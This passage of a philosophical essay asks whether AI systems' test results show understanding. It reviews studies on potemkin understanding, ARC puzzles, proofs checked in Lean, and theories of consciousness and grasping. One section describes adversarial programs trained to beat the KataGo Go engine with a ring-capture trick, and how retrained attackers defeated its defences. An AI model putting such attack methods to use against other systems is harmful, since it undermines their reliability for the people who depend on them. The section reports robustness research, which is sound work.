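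if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets everything in the keystone set right has understood the concept. The set is minimal because it contains only the items needed to guarantee understanding.

The guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h, and a language model might have one that no person would have. If a model gets everything in S right but its interpretation is not f\*, Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding". They conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if models can have exactly the interpretations that people can have, though it would be enough if every interpretation a model could have were also one that a person could have. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a person's chance of passing a keystone test without understanding is zero by definition, but a model's chance is unknown.

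Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models that can define a concept fail to apply it. They tested Llama-3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the initial test of understanding, on the grounds that people who can clearly define a concept understand it. The models then had to classify examples of the concept, generate examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit it.

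The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40 per cent of the generation tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but produced words that didn't rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then seemed to recognise the mistake.

The reported failure rate for classification was 0.55, but the models misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples. Random guessing gets half the answers right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to give a guesser a score of 1. Critics complain that the doubling inflates the results. It does invite a misreading, because the same table gives undoubled rates for the other two tasks, which makes classification look like the hardest task when the models made the fewest errors on it. But some critics have halved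 all the rates, which is also a mistake, because guessing would not succeed half the time on a task such as writing a valid Shakespearean sonnet.

A more serious objection is that definitions may not be keystones even for people, since students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, though they judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes. They also tried longer keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that these predicted success on further questions only a little better. That makes the objection less damaging, but without human scores we cannot tell how much larger the gap between defining and applying is in models than in people.

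The formal definition is also stricter than our ordinary standard. A poet who knows what a haiku is may miscount the syllables in one line. If we take her judgment of that line literally, her interpretation differs from f\*, but most people would call the mistake a slip. Failures on a third of the tasks are harder to excuse as slips. However, the seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

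### Right answers from unintended rules

A system can also answer correctly by using a pattern that the test's designers did not intend. One way to look for such patterns is to ask the system what rule it followed.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this with puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

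Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each puzzle either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as an image, and had to give both the new grid and the rule. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or incorrect. The table gives percentages for the setting in which models could also run Python code. The human data come from an earlier study in which people saw images.

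| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | about 27 (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | about 27 (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | about 19 (text) |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | about 7 (images) |

In one puzzle, the right answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to choose the second smallest of the digits that appeared least often. This gave the right answer only because of how someone had numbered the colours. Different numbers could have made it fail, although the puzzle would have looked the same to a person.

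o3 produced correct grids slightly more often than people did, but Beger and colleagues argue that this score overestimates its competence because o3 missed the intended idea more often. Most of its correct grids still came with the intended rule, so its score was some evidence that it had grasped the idea. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because nobody has tested whether people who saw the digits would use the same shortcuts, and the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct grids.

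The method assumes that the rule a model states is the one it followed. The model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. This supports the assumption, but a model could still describe a different method from the one it used to reach the grid.

Explanations are less reliable in some other tasks. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, studied language models that tried to make compiled programs run better or to choose good settings for training a neural network. The models often succeeded but explained their success wrongly when its causes were hard to observe. When the causes were easier to observe, they often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it. The gap between success and correct explanation was about 31 percentage points in one direction and 30 in the other. The study covered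 only two kinds of task, so it is too early to say how general the pattern is.

Chacón Sartori concludes that neither success nor a correct explanation is enough to attribute understanding. But failing at a task seems to count less against understanding than explaining it wrongly. A doctor may understand exactly why a patient is ill and be unable to cure her. Someone who cures patients but is always wrong about why the treatment works understands much less.

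### Repeating the tests on newer models

The models that Beger and colleagues tested in 2025 are no longer the best. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, extended the approach to three newer proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two others, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. They reasoned that someone who has grasped a puzzle's rule can do more with it than fill in one grid. For each of 400 public ARC puzzles, a model therefore had five further tasks:

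- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to one that could have produced it

On the standard grid-completion task, the three proprietary models got 84 to 89 per cent right, MiniMax about 73 and Kimi about 63. Each model passed all five further tasks on between 21 and 58 per cent of the puzzles. Kimi ranked last at completing grids, but it passed all five tasks on nearly twice as many puzzles as MiniMax and about as many as Claude.

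Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that passed each of five independent tasks 85 per cent of the time would pass all five only about 44 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the models passed all five more often than they would have if the tasks had been independent. A lower pass rate for all five tasks than for one is therefore not in itself a sign that a model lacks understanding.

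Their results on new puzzles are more worrying. Some of the models had probably trained on the public puzzles, so the team made 50 more by hand, and every model's score for passing all five tasks fell to between 1 and 8 per cent. The team estimated that the new puzzles were also harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole fall. Two or three team members tried each puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one completed the grid correctly. They did not measure how often people would pass all five tasks.

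Beger and colleagues also found that models often produced a correct rule but gave answers that contradicted it. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong, the program and the answer agreed in only about 21 per cent of cases. The comparison itself largely explains this low figure, because a program that follows the right rule will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. But the figure does show that most of these wrong answers did not come from applying the model's own program. Each task also began in a new conversation, so the model had no access to the program, whereas a person would normally remember the rule from one task to the next.

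In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models more examples of the same rule. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and each puzzle had ten test grids instead of three. They tested models whose weights are public, including Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B and several versions of Qwen. Qwen3.5-27B had the best average score, with 63 per cent of grids correct, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

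That score is low for consistency, but it is far above the roughly 1 per cent of puzzles on which a model with an independent 63 per cent chance on each grid would get all ten right. The model's successes must therefore cluster, as they would if it had found the rule, or something close to it, for some puzzles and not for others. Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that the models grouped puzzles mainly by what happened to the objects, such as moving or recolouring, and less by the broader concepts that ConceptARC is meant to test.

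The follow-up studies of 2026 found the same kind of gap in newer models. None tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, so we cannot assume it has the same weaknesses.

### The blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Ordinary tests can miss a weakness that a determined opponent would find. The clearest example comes from the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Goldstein and Stanovsky credit chess engines with functional understanding of chess. The best Go programs also beat every human player in normal games, so they seem to deserve the same credit for Go.

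In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program to find weaknesses in a frozen copy of KataGo by playing against it. This took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level.

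The attacker lost to amateurs but beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move, the attacker won 72 per cent of the time.

This may seem easy to fix, since one can quickly tell a beginner how to avoid the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

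- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won up to 92 per cent of its games with a slight variation on the same trick.
- Tseng and colleagues put an attacker and a defender through nine rounds of training against each other. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker won 81 per cent of its games after using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power.
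- They trained a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, to see whether the original design was to blame. The trick worked on that too.

Tseng and colleagues concluded that some defences stopped known attacks but none withstood newly trained attackers. A defence that worked only against the exact attacks already used against it would look like memorisation. The small variations that defeated these programs made little difference to human players.

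One could object that the test was unfair. A human champion might also have strange weaknesses, but nobody has searched for them by playing endless games against a champion who could not learn between games. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, but we do not conclude that people cannot see. The objection has some force, and it would be wrong to say that KataGo understood nothing about Go. But surrounding stones is central to the game, and the program made a mistake about it that amateurs could see and avoid. Its record against champions was good evidence of great skill, but much weaker evidence that it had grasped a principle covering every position.

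### When the format hides an ability

A failed test can be just as misleading. With the invented numbers for the human exam, a student who understands the subject has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and one who doesn't has a 95 per cent chance. A fail therefore reduces the probability that she understands from 50 to 5 per cent. But suppose the exam is in tiny print, so that students who understand the subject fail 60 per cent of the time and those who don't fail 90 per cent of the time. A fail would then reduce the probability only to 40 per cent, and it might be better evidence of poor eyesight than of a lack of understanding.

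The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that comparisons between people and machines often ignore constraints on performance. For example, small changes to an image can make a machine misidentify it while people seem unaffected, but this may be partly because human eyes cannot detect the changes. Firestone recommended giving people and machines similar limitations, or adapting the task to be fair to each.

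Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf think it is a form of anthropocentric bias to assume that a language model lacks a competence whenever it fails a test of it. For instance, a model asked whether a sentence is grammatical has to process a question about grammar as well as the sentence. It may do better if researchers instead check whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical version of a sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a successful method just because people would use a different one. Their warning applies to some of the unintended rules in the ConceptARC study, though not to those that depend on arbitrary digits.

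The same study contains good evidence of hidden ability. When the models were given images instead of text, their accuracy fell sharply, but they often still stated the intended rule. o3 gave the right rule on 40 per cent of puzzles but the right grid on only 29 per cent. For Gemini, the figures were about 24 and 6 per cent. One reason for the gap is that the models had trouble working out the grid's size. Judging Gemini by its grids alone would have missed most of the puzzles on which it had found the rule.

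A model may also fail a test because it has no way to carry out a solution it has worked out. One reasoning model wrote that a puzzle was impossible when it could only produce text, but solved the puzzle once it could use software tools. The failure looked like a limit on its reasoning, but its later success suggests that much of the difficulty lay in carrying out the solution.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, shows how large such effects can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules the player has to discover by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about half a per cent when the benchmark came out in March. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used features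 OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the record of earlier events that it can draw on.

The Foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure for comparing models, because they all get the same harness. But the fairest figure for ranking models may not be the best guide to what one of them can do. A player who can't keep useful notes during a long game may lose track of things she correctly worked out earlier. If this happened to Astra, the lower score underestimates its ability to discover rules.

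The other possibility is that the second harness did some of the work itself, so the near-perfect score belongs to the model and harness together. The score would still have value, since people also rely on notes and tools, but the model might not do as well on a task for which nobody had built a suitable harness. The two scores are not enough to tell which possibility is correct. Researchers could compare how the model does with each harness on new games, and check whether the extra features help with long tasks in general or only with this benchmark.

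If people can blame the format of a test for every failure, no test will ever count against a system. Anyone who blames the format should therefore predict that the system will succeed once researchers remove a particular obstacle and leave the rest of the task as difficult as before. If the system still fails, that obstacle can no longer excuse the failure.

### What a checked proof establishes

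A proof contains its own reasons, so mathematics might seem to avoid these problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt. In October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

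If Lean accepts a proof, we can be very confident that the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions the proof uses, even if we know nothing about who or what wrote it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians wanted to prove, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

Lean verifies a proof by checking the form of each step, so it is itself a syntactic system. Few people would say that it understands the theorems it accepts. The result would be the same whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a program that tried millions of combinations of symbols until one worked. A successful check therefore establishes that the theorem holds, but not that anyone understands why.

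People can also have a proof without grasping why a theorem is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check a great many cases, and some mathematicians were disappointed because it gave little insight into why four colours are enough. Similarly, a student may check a long proof line by line and find no mistakes but be unable to state its main idea.

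Finding a proof is better evidence of understanding than checking one. For a hard theorem, there are so many possible sequences of steps that blind search has almost no chance, so a system that finds a proof must have an effective way of choosing what to try. The evidence is weaker if the system adapted a proof of a very similar theorem, since that may have taken little insight, but when no known method came close to working, its success is much harder to explain without some grasp of the mathematics.

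One could then question the system about its proof, as Turing's examiner questioned the machine about its sonnet. In Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, one multiplies together the primes on any finite list and adds one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. Someone who understands this can adapt the proof to primes that are one less than a multiple of four, such as 3, 7 and 11, by multiplying the primes on the list together, then by four, and subtracting one. She can also see why the same method does not work directly for primes that are one more than a multiple of four. A number of that kind may have no prime factors of the same kind, as with 21, whose prime factors are 3 and 7.

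These questions are in textbooks, so a language model might answer them from memory. A new theorem is not in any textbook, so an examiner could remove one of its assumptions and ask where the proof breaks down, or present a similar but false theorem and ask why the method fails. Good answers would be much stronger evidence that the system grasps why the theorem holds than another proof accepted by Lean.

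### Which results weigh most

A hard test can be better evidence of understanding than an easy one, even if a system that understands is less likely to pass it. To use invented numbers again, suppose a system that understood a subject would pass a hard test 80 per cent of the time, and one that didn't would pass 10 per cent. Starting from even odds, a pass would raise the probability of understanding to about 89 per cent. A pass on the easier exam, where the rates were 95 and 70 per cent, raised it to only 58 per cent.

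Transfer to new problems can provide this kind of evidence, as it would if the girl who recites the seven times table could also work out seven times thirteen. But a question can be new without being very different from old ones. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, looked for weaknesses by making natural variations in simple problems. This is a good way to detect a system that has learned only one version of a problem, because someone who understands a sum about apples should not need to learn it again for pears. Success on such variations is weaker evidence than success in applying an old principle in an unfamiliar setting, such as an invented game.

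Coherence across different tasks is useful evidence of understanding because a shortcut that works for one task may not work for another. In a small experiment with GPT-5.4, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five of their tasks and tested it again. Trying the five tasks once each exposed a failure 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.2 per cent for trying a single task five times. The difference is modest, but it suggests that varying the tasks exposes more failures than repeating one.

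Mistakes can be coherent. Someone who thinks that a haiku has an eight-syllable line will define haikus wrongly, write them wrongly and reject good ones, all for the same reason. He has a definite idea of a haiku, and one correction will fix all three errors. A model that gives the right definition and then breaks it at random is harder to interpret. Coherence on one pair of tasks also does not guarantee coherence on another. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to judge their own examples, GPT-4o's judgements were inconsistent with its examples about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini's less than 2 per cent. But when models wrote and graded answers to further questions, about a third of o3-mini's grades were not what they should have been.

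Resistance to attack can be the strongest evidence of the three, because the attacker is looking for cases in which a shortcut fails. Its strength depends on how hard the attacker has looked. KataGo's improved version had a perfect record against the original attacker, but this turned out to be very weak evidence. The attackers should be people who did not build the system, and they should start after its training has finished and adapt to its answers. If they found only mistakes that experts also make, a collection of shortcuts would be a poor explanation of the system's success. But if they found a trap that any beginner could see, as happened in Go, more wins against champions would not remove the doubt about the system's understanding.

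## Whether understanding requires conscious experience

A system could do well on all of these tests without our knowing whether it experienced anything. If understanding requires experience and Z has none, then Z understands nothing, however well it does. But some thinkers deny that anything could match a person's performance without being conscious, so Z may have experiences.

### Whether an equal performer could lack experience

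*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi) quotes Roger Penrose as saying in a debate that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires some awareness, at least as people normally use the words. This does not show that an unconscious computer would perform any worse. To argue that it would, Penrose relies on an argument from mathematics, which he set out in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

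The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could derive theorems one after another. Take any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that is true if and only if F does not prove it. He also showed that F cannot prove G(F) if F is consistent, so in that case G(F) is true. Penrose then argues roughly as follows:

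1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the truths of arithmetic that a mathematician can come to see.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
3. She can therefore see that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. Therefore F does not prove everything she can see, which contradicts the supposition.

Since F could be any such system, Penrose concludes that no program can reproduce a mathematician's understanding. He thinks this understanding depends on consciousness, which in turn depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

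Most critics reject the second step. Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F itself can normally prove this conditional. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But if F captures all her mathematical reasoning, she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from logical axioms that he thought were secure, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

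Penrose replies that mathematicians find and correct such mistakes, so the argument should concern what they would accept after careful reflection. But a program that captured their corrected reasoning might be so long and obscure that nobody could recognise it as theirs or tell whether it was consistent. David Chalmers has also argued that merely assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction, even if the mind is not a computer.

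Even if Penrose's argument worked, he would need a further argument to show that consciousness explains the difference. Penrose's argument would also give us no reason to expect a computer to fail any particular exam, because a formal system can prove infinitely many mathematical truths without proving all of them. The proofs by OpenAI's models therefore do not refute Penrose, but his argument does not rule out Z either.

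In 1995, Chalmers gave a different reason for thinking that certain equal performers would be conscious. His "fading qualia" argument concerns the felt qualities of experience, or qualia, such as the way red looks. It develops Pylyshyn's case of surgeons who replace a person's brain cells one by one with chips. The finished silicon brain has the same functional organisation as the old one, because its parts affect one another in the same pattern. If it has no experience, the person's experience must have disappeared during the replacement.

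Suppose a person's brain cells were replaced one by one with silicon chips, and her conscious experience disappeared along the way. It might disappear all at once, but it is hard to believe that a single brain cell could make the difference between vivid experience and none. If it faded instead, then halfway through she might look at a bright red shirt and experience only a faint pink, while sincerely judging and saying that it was bright red. She would be attentive and rational but wrong about nearly everything she experienced. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon brain would probably have the same experiences as the original.

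Searle imagined a similar patient who realises that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he can see perfectly well. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain would correspond to these new thoughts, because its organisation has not changed. Some people with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see, so such mistakes are possible. But their brains no longer work normally, whereas the halfway patient's brain does everything it did before. Chalmers's argument therefore seems strong, although it shows that fading is implausible, not impossible.

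Chalmers's argument has little bearing on Z, because matching a person's outputs is much easier than matching the organisation of a brain. Block's lookup table would match a person's outputs, but someone who accepts the argument can still deny that the table experiences anything. A language model's organisation is also very different from a brain's. Chalmers said in 2022 that the language models of the time were probably not conscious.

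Searle thinks a system that performs as well as a person could lack experience even if it had the same organisation as a brain, because it might still lack the brain's causal powers.

### An argument that language models are not conscious

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) argues that present language models are not conscious. He asks what a testable theory of consciousness could imply about them, without relying on any particular theory. To test a theory, a scientist compares its predictions about a system's experience, based on how the system works, with what she infers about that experience from the system's behaviour, including its reports.

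Now suppose she replaces the system with another that gives the same outputs but works differently, such as a lookup table. She draws the same inference because its behaviour is the same. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches her inference, and Hoel counts this as refuting the theory. If the prediction could never change, the theory depends only on behaviour, and no test could refute it. Hoel calls such theories trivial. An example is the theory that anything that acts conscious is conscious.

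Hoel thinks that language models are especially vulnerable to this dilemma. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a much simpler system could in principle give the same outputs. No testable and non-trivial theory could count that simpler system as conscious, so Hoel argues that none could count the model as conscious either. He thinks people escape the dilemma because they never stop learning. He suggests that consciousness is linked to continual learning and says that his disproof might not hold for a model that learned continually.

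The argument has at least two weak points. First, the scientist would not have to draw the same inference after the replacement. Like the chemistry teacher who heard about the earpiece, a scientist who learned that the answers came from a table could stop inferring that the system was conscious, and a theory that implied it was unconscious would then match her inference. Second, the last step does not follow. If no testable theory could imply that language models are conscious, then science could not establish that they are, but they could still be conscious unless every fact about consciousness could be captured by a testable theory.

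Z is therefore still a reasonable supposition. Nobody has shown that a system that performs equally well would have to be conscious, and if Hoel is right, some systems that perform impressively already lack experience. But one can accept that these systems lack experience without concluding that they lack understanding.

### Believing something and grasping it

David Bourget argues in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2015) that experience is essential to understanding because it is essential to grasping. He gives the example of learning at school that the sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the earth. He easily believed this but found it hard to grasp. A comparison to a basketball and an apple seed made it easier, especially when he pictured them side by side. He already believed the fact, so the comparison gave him something other than a new belief about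 it.

Bourget gives several examples of the same kind. Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows all about the dangers, but she quits only when a colleague who smokes develops lung cancer. A student checks every step of a proof and trusts that it is correct, but only later sees how the conclusion follows. In Bourget's version of the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary has lived in a black-and-white room and cannot imagine colours. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, but she grasps this only when she leaves the room and sees something red.

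Other facts seem to be beyond anyone's grasp. The sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10^18 cubic kilometres. Bourget can use this figure in calculations, but he says that changing the exponent from 18 to 19 would not change what was going through his mind. He thinks that when people reason about large numbers, they mostly grasp the numerals and the rules for using them. People can easily see that 7 × 100 = 700, but it is much harder to see that 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, which is the same equation in binary. If people grasped the numbers themselves, the two equations would be equally obvious.

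Bourget explains these cases with what he calls the phenomenal theory. On this theory, grasping a proposition at a given moment means having an experience with that proposition as its content, one that presents things as being that way. A sleeping person can still grasp what red is like in a looser sense, because she is disposed to have the right experiences when she needs them.

The theory seems to demand too much in the case of the sun, since nobody can picture exactly 1,300,000 times the volume of something. Bourget's later chapter, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, allows for partial grasping. A thought grasps its content to the extent that it consists of experiences, or dispositions to have experiences, of close versions of all the parts of that content. His example is Tara, a twelve-year-old who is good at maths and has read about the sun's volume in a reliable book.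 When she finds a scale drawing, she experiences one sphere as roughly 1.3 million times bigger than another. She doesn't experience the sun or the earth, so her grasp improves but remains incomplete.

Bourget also holds that understanding a theory or an explanation requires grasping the relevant propositions. If he is right about both claims, Z understands nothing. All of Z's thoughts would be "empty", Bourget's term for thoughts without the right experiences.

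### Objections to the inferential theory

The main alternative is what Bourget calls the inferential theory, which holds that a thinker grasps a proposition to the extent that she can draw the right inferences from it and act on them. Hills's account of understanding why, which involves six abilities, is a theory of this kind. If Z has thoughts at all, it could grasp a great deal on such a theory, so whether Z understands depends largely on whether Bourget's objections to the theory succeed.

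One objection is that nobody can say how many inferences are enough for understanding. Suppose we measure someone's grasp of a proposition by the fraction of its consequences she can infer. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, and a human brain can draw only finitely many, so everyone's grasp would be zero, which is absurd. If we instead count the consequences she could infer if she were perfectly rational and knew all of logic, she would fully grasp everything she could think, which is also absurd.

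This shows that one simple way of measuring a grasp fails, but the same problem arises for other abilities. A good cook could prepare infinitely many slightly different meals but will prepare only finitely many, and we still judge how well she cooks from the ones that matter. Bourget's later theory also depends on a measure he does not provide, since it appeals to experiences of "close versions" and he does not explain how to measure closeness. Yet in his earlier paper he rejected a theory of partial grasping because nobody could say what made two contents relevantly similar.

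He also argues that inferences are neither sufficient nor necessary for grasping. From the figure for the sun's volume, he can infer that the sun is bigger than his house and would make a bad tennis ball, but he does not grasp how big it is. Someone who has never seen colours could learn to draw more inferences about them than most sighted people can. Inferences are not necessary because you grasp the shape of a sheet of paper perfectly when you look at it, even if you cannot infer that two triangles put together would make the same shape.

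A defender of the inferential theory can reply that the first of these examples leaves out some abilities. The conclusion about the tennis ball would still follow if the sun were a tenth of its size, so reaching that conclusion does not show that someone is sensitive to how big the sun is. The example of the sheet of paper is also less clear than Bourget suggests. It would be strange to say that someone looking at the sheet grasped its shape perfectly if she could not tell it from a circle or recognise it a moment later. Colour is a harder case for the inferential theory and probably gives Bourget his best examples.

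He also objects that it seems informative to say Jane quit smoking because she finally grasped the danger, yet if grasping the danger just is being disposed to act on what she believed about it, we would be saying that she began to act on her belief because she became disposed to. That explanation is thin, but it need not be empty. When we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, we imply that it would also have broken in many other situations. Similarly, Jane's new disposition might show in how she advises her children and what she says to other smokers.

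Bourget's last objection is that people in his examples come to grasp much more while their ability to draw inferences barely changes. Whether this is true of the sun example depends on what the comparison with the basketball adds.

### What the basketball and the seed add

A sphere with 1.3 million times the volume of another is about 109 times as wide, because 109 × 109 × 109 is about 1.3 million. If a basketball about 24 centimetres across stands for the sun, the earth should be about 2.2 millimetres across, roughly the size of a large mustard seed. An apple seed has several times the volume of a ball that small, but people who find the comparison helpful rarely notice the error. The experience the comparison gives them therefore cannot be very precise. Bourget allows for this, since he thinks they grasp only a vague version of the relation.

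The comparison also gives people new abilities. Someone who has read only the figure of 1.3 million may imagine the earth as a speck of dust next to a ball, because few people think to take a cube root. After seeing a scale drawing, she can tell at a glance that a poster is wrong if it shows the sun ten times as wide as the earth. She can also guess how big the earth would be if the sun were the size of a beach ball. Bourget stipulates that Tara is good at reasoning about the sun's volume, but that doesn't mean she could already do these things without a calculation. In his standard for understanding a theory, De Regt similarly distinguishes calculating a result from seeing roughly what will happen.

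Tara gains the experience and the ability together, so we cannot tell from her case which of them matters for understanding. But the two could occur separately. Suppose that Ben studies the drawing and can call up a vivid image of it at will, but he is no better than before at estimating sizes and does not notice when a poster is badly wrong. Clara cannot form mental images, but she has practised until she can say at once how big the earth would be next to any ball that someone mentions. Bourget's theory implies that Ben has the better grasp, unless Clara has some other relevant experience, while an ability theory implies that Clara does. Many people would probably say that Clara grasps how big the sun is but hesitate to say the same of Ben.

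Clara's case is realistic, since some people report having no visual imagery, a condition called aphantasia. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues reported in 2021 that when people with aphantasia drew photographs of rooms from memory, they included fewer objects than other people but placed them about as accurately. This suggests that someone can remember spatial relations without picturing them. Bourget could reply that they have some other kind of experience, perhaps without noticing it, since he thinks many of the experiences involved in thought go unnoticed. That may be true, but it makes his theory harder to test, because Clara could report no image and still have the experience that grasping requires.

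Bourget considers a case like Ben's, that of a person whose experiences have become cut off from the rest of his thinking. He sees no reason to deny that this person grasps what he experiences, and adds that intuitions about far-fetched cases don't matter. He wants to know what realistic examples have in common, much as a biologist wants to know what whales have in common with other mammals. But in realistic examples people usually gain experience and ability together, so studying those examples alone will not show whether grasping consists in experience or in ability.

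McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, agrees with Bourget that grasping involves experience but thinks experience is not enough. She imagines that Mary leaves her room and finds the colours so overwhelming that she cannot connect them with anything she knows. McSweeney draws on an idea of the philosopher Edmund Husserl to argue that we grasp a proposition by matching what we think with what we experience. Someone who has read many unillustrated books about agave plants may know that one species has wider leaves than another, but still be unable to tell them apart or imagine the difference. McSweeney says this person does not grasp the difference.

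She may be right, but the reader of agave books lacks an ability as well as a match. A camera that named each species would let the reader sort the plants without the right experience, while learning to sort them by eye would give her the experience and the ability together. McSweeney also suggests that the two camps may be talking past each other about different phenomena. This seems likely, because people want both to use what they know and to know what things are like, and "grasp" is a natural word for both.

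On Bourget's theory, how far Z falls short of a person depends on the topic. The difference is greatest for colours, pains and sadness, which people can experience. It is much smaller for quarks and hundred-dimensional spaces, because people cannot fully experience those either. Bourget says mathematicians rely on trained symbol manipulation and on experiences of simpler things, such as flat diagrams. If most of a physicist's understanding of quarks is such manipulation, an unconscious system that was better at it would lack only her diagrams and other partial aids. One could accept Bourget's theory and still think Z had most of what makes the physicist an expert.

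### Thinking without consciousness

If people often think without being conscious of it, experience may matter less than Bourget believes. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, claims that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. He uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of the mind at once. Masley says that when thinking does depend on consciousness, it depends on access consciousness, which he thinks current AI models can reproduce. He doesn't claim that these models have experience.

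Everyday examples support the first half of his claim. When you read that someone rowed to the bank and tied up the boat, you do not usually notice that "bank" could have meant a place that keeps money. You unconsciously used the rest of the sentence to choose the right meaning, and experienced only the result. Speaking is similar. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi point out that our words often seem to compose themselves while we follow along.

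Pepperell (2022), in *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?*, asks readers to find a word that goes with "print", "berry" and "bird". You may feel slightly tense as you search and slightly pleased when you think of "blue". Pepperell takes such experiences to be part of human understanding and suggests that consciousness helps to explain why people outperform machines at some tasks. But most people cannot say how they came up with "blue". They were conscious of the question, some failed guesses and the answer, but mostly not of the search that produced it. Machines have also improved a great deal since 2022. If consciousness explained people's advantage, we would have to say either that the improved machines have become more conscious or that they do the same things in another way.

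Searle's answer to some of these examples is that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could become conscious. Your belief that Paris is in France qualifies while you are asleep, but the processes that select the meaning of a word do not, because nobody could ever become conscious of them. On this view, these processes are just events in the brain, not thinking. But this doesn't explain how such events can do what would look like understanding if a person did it deliberately.

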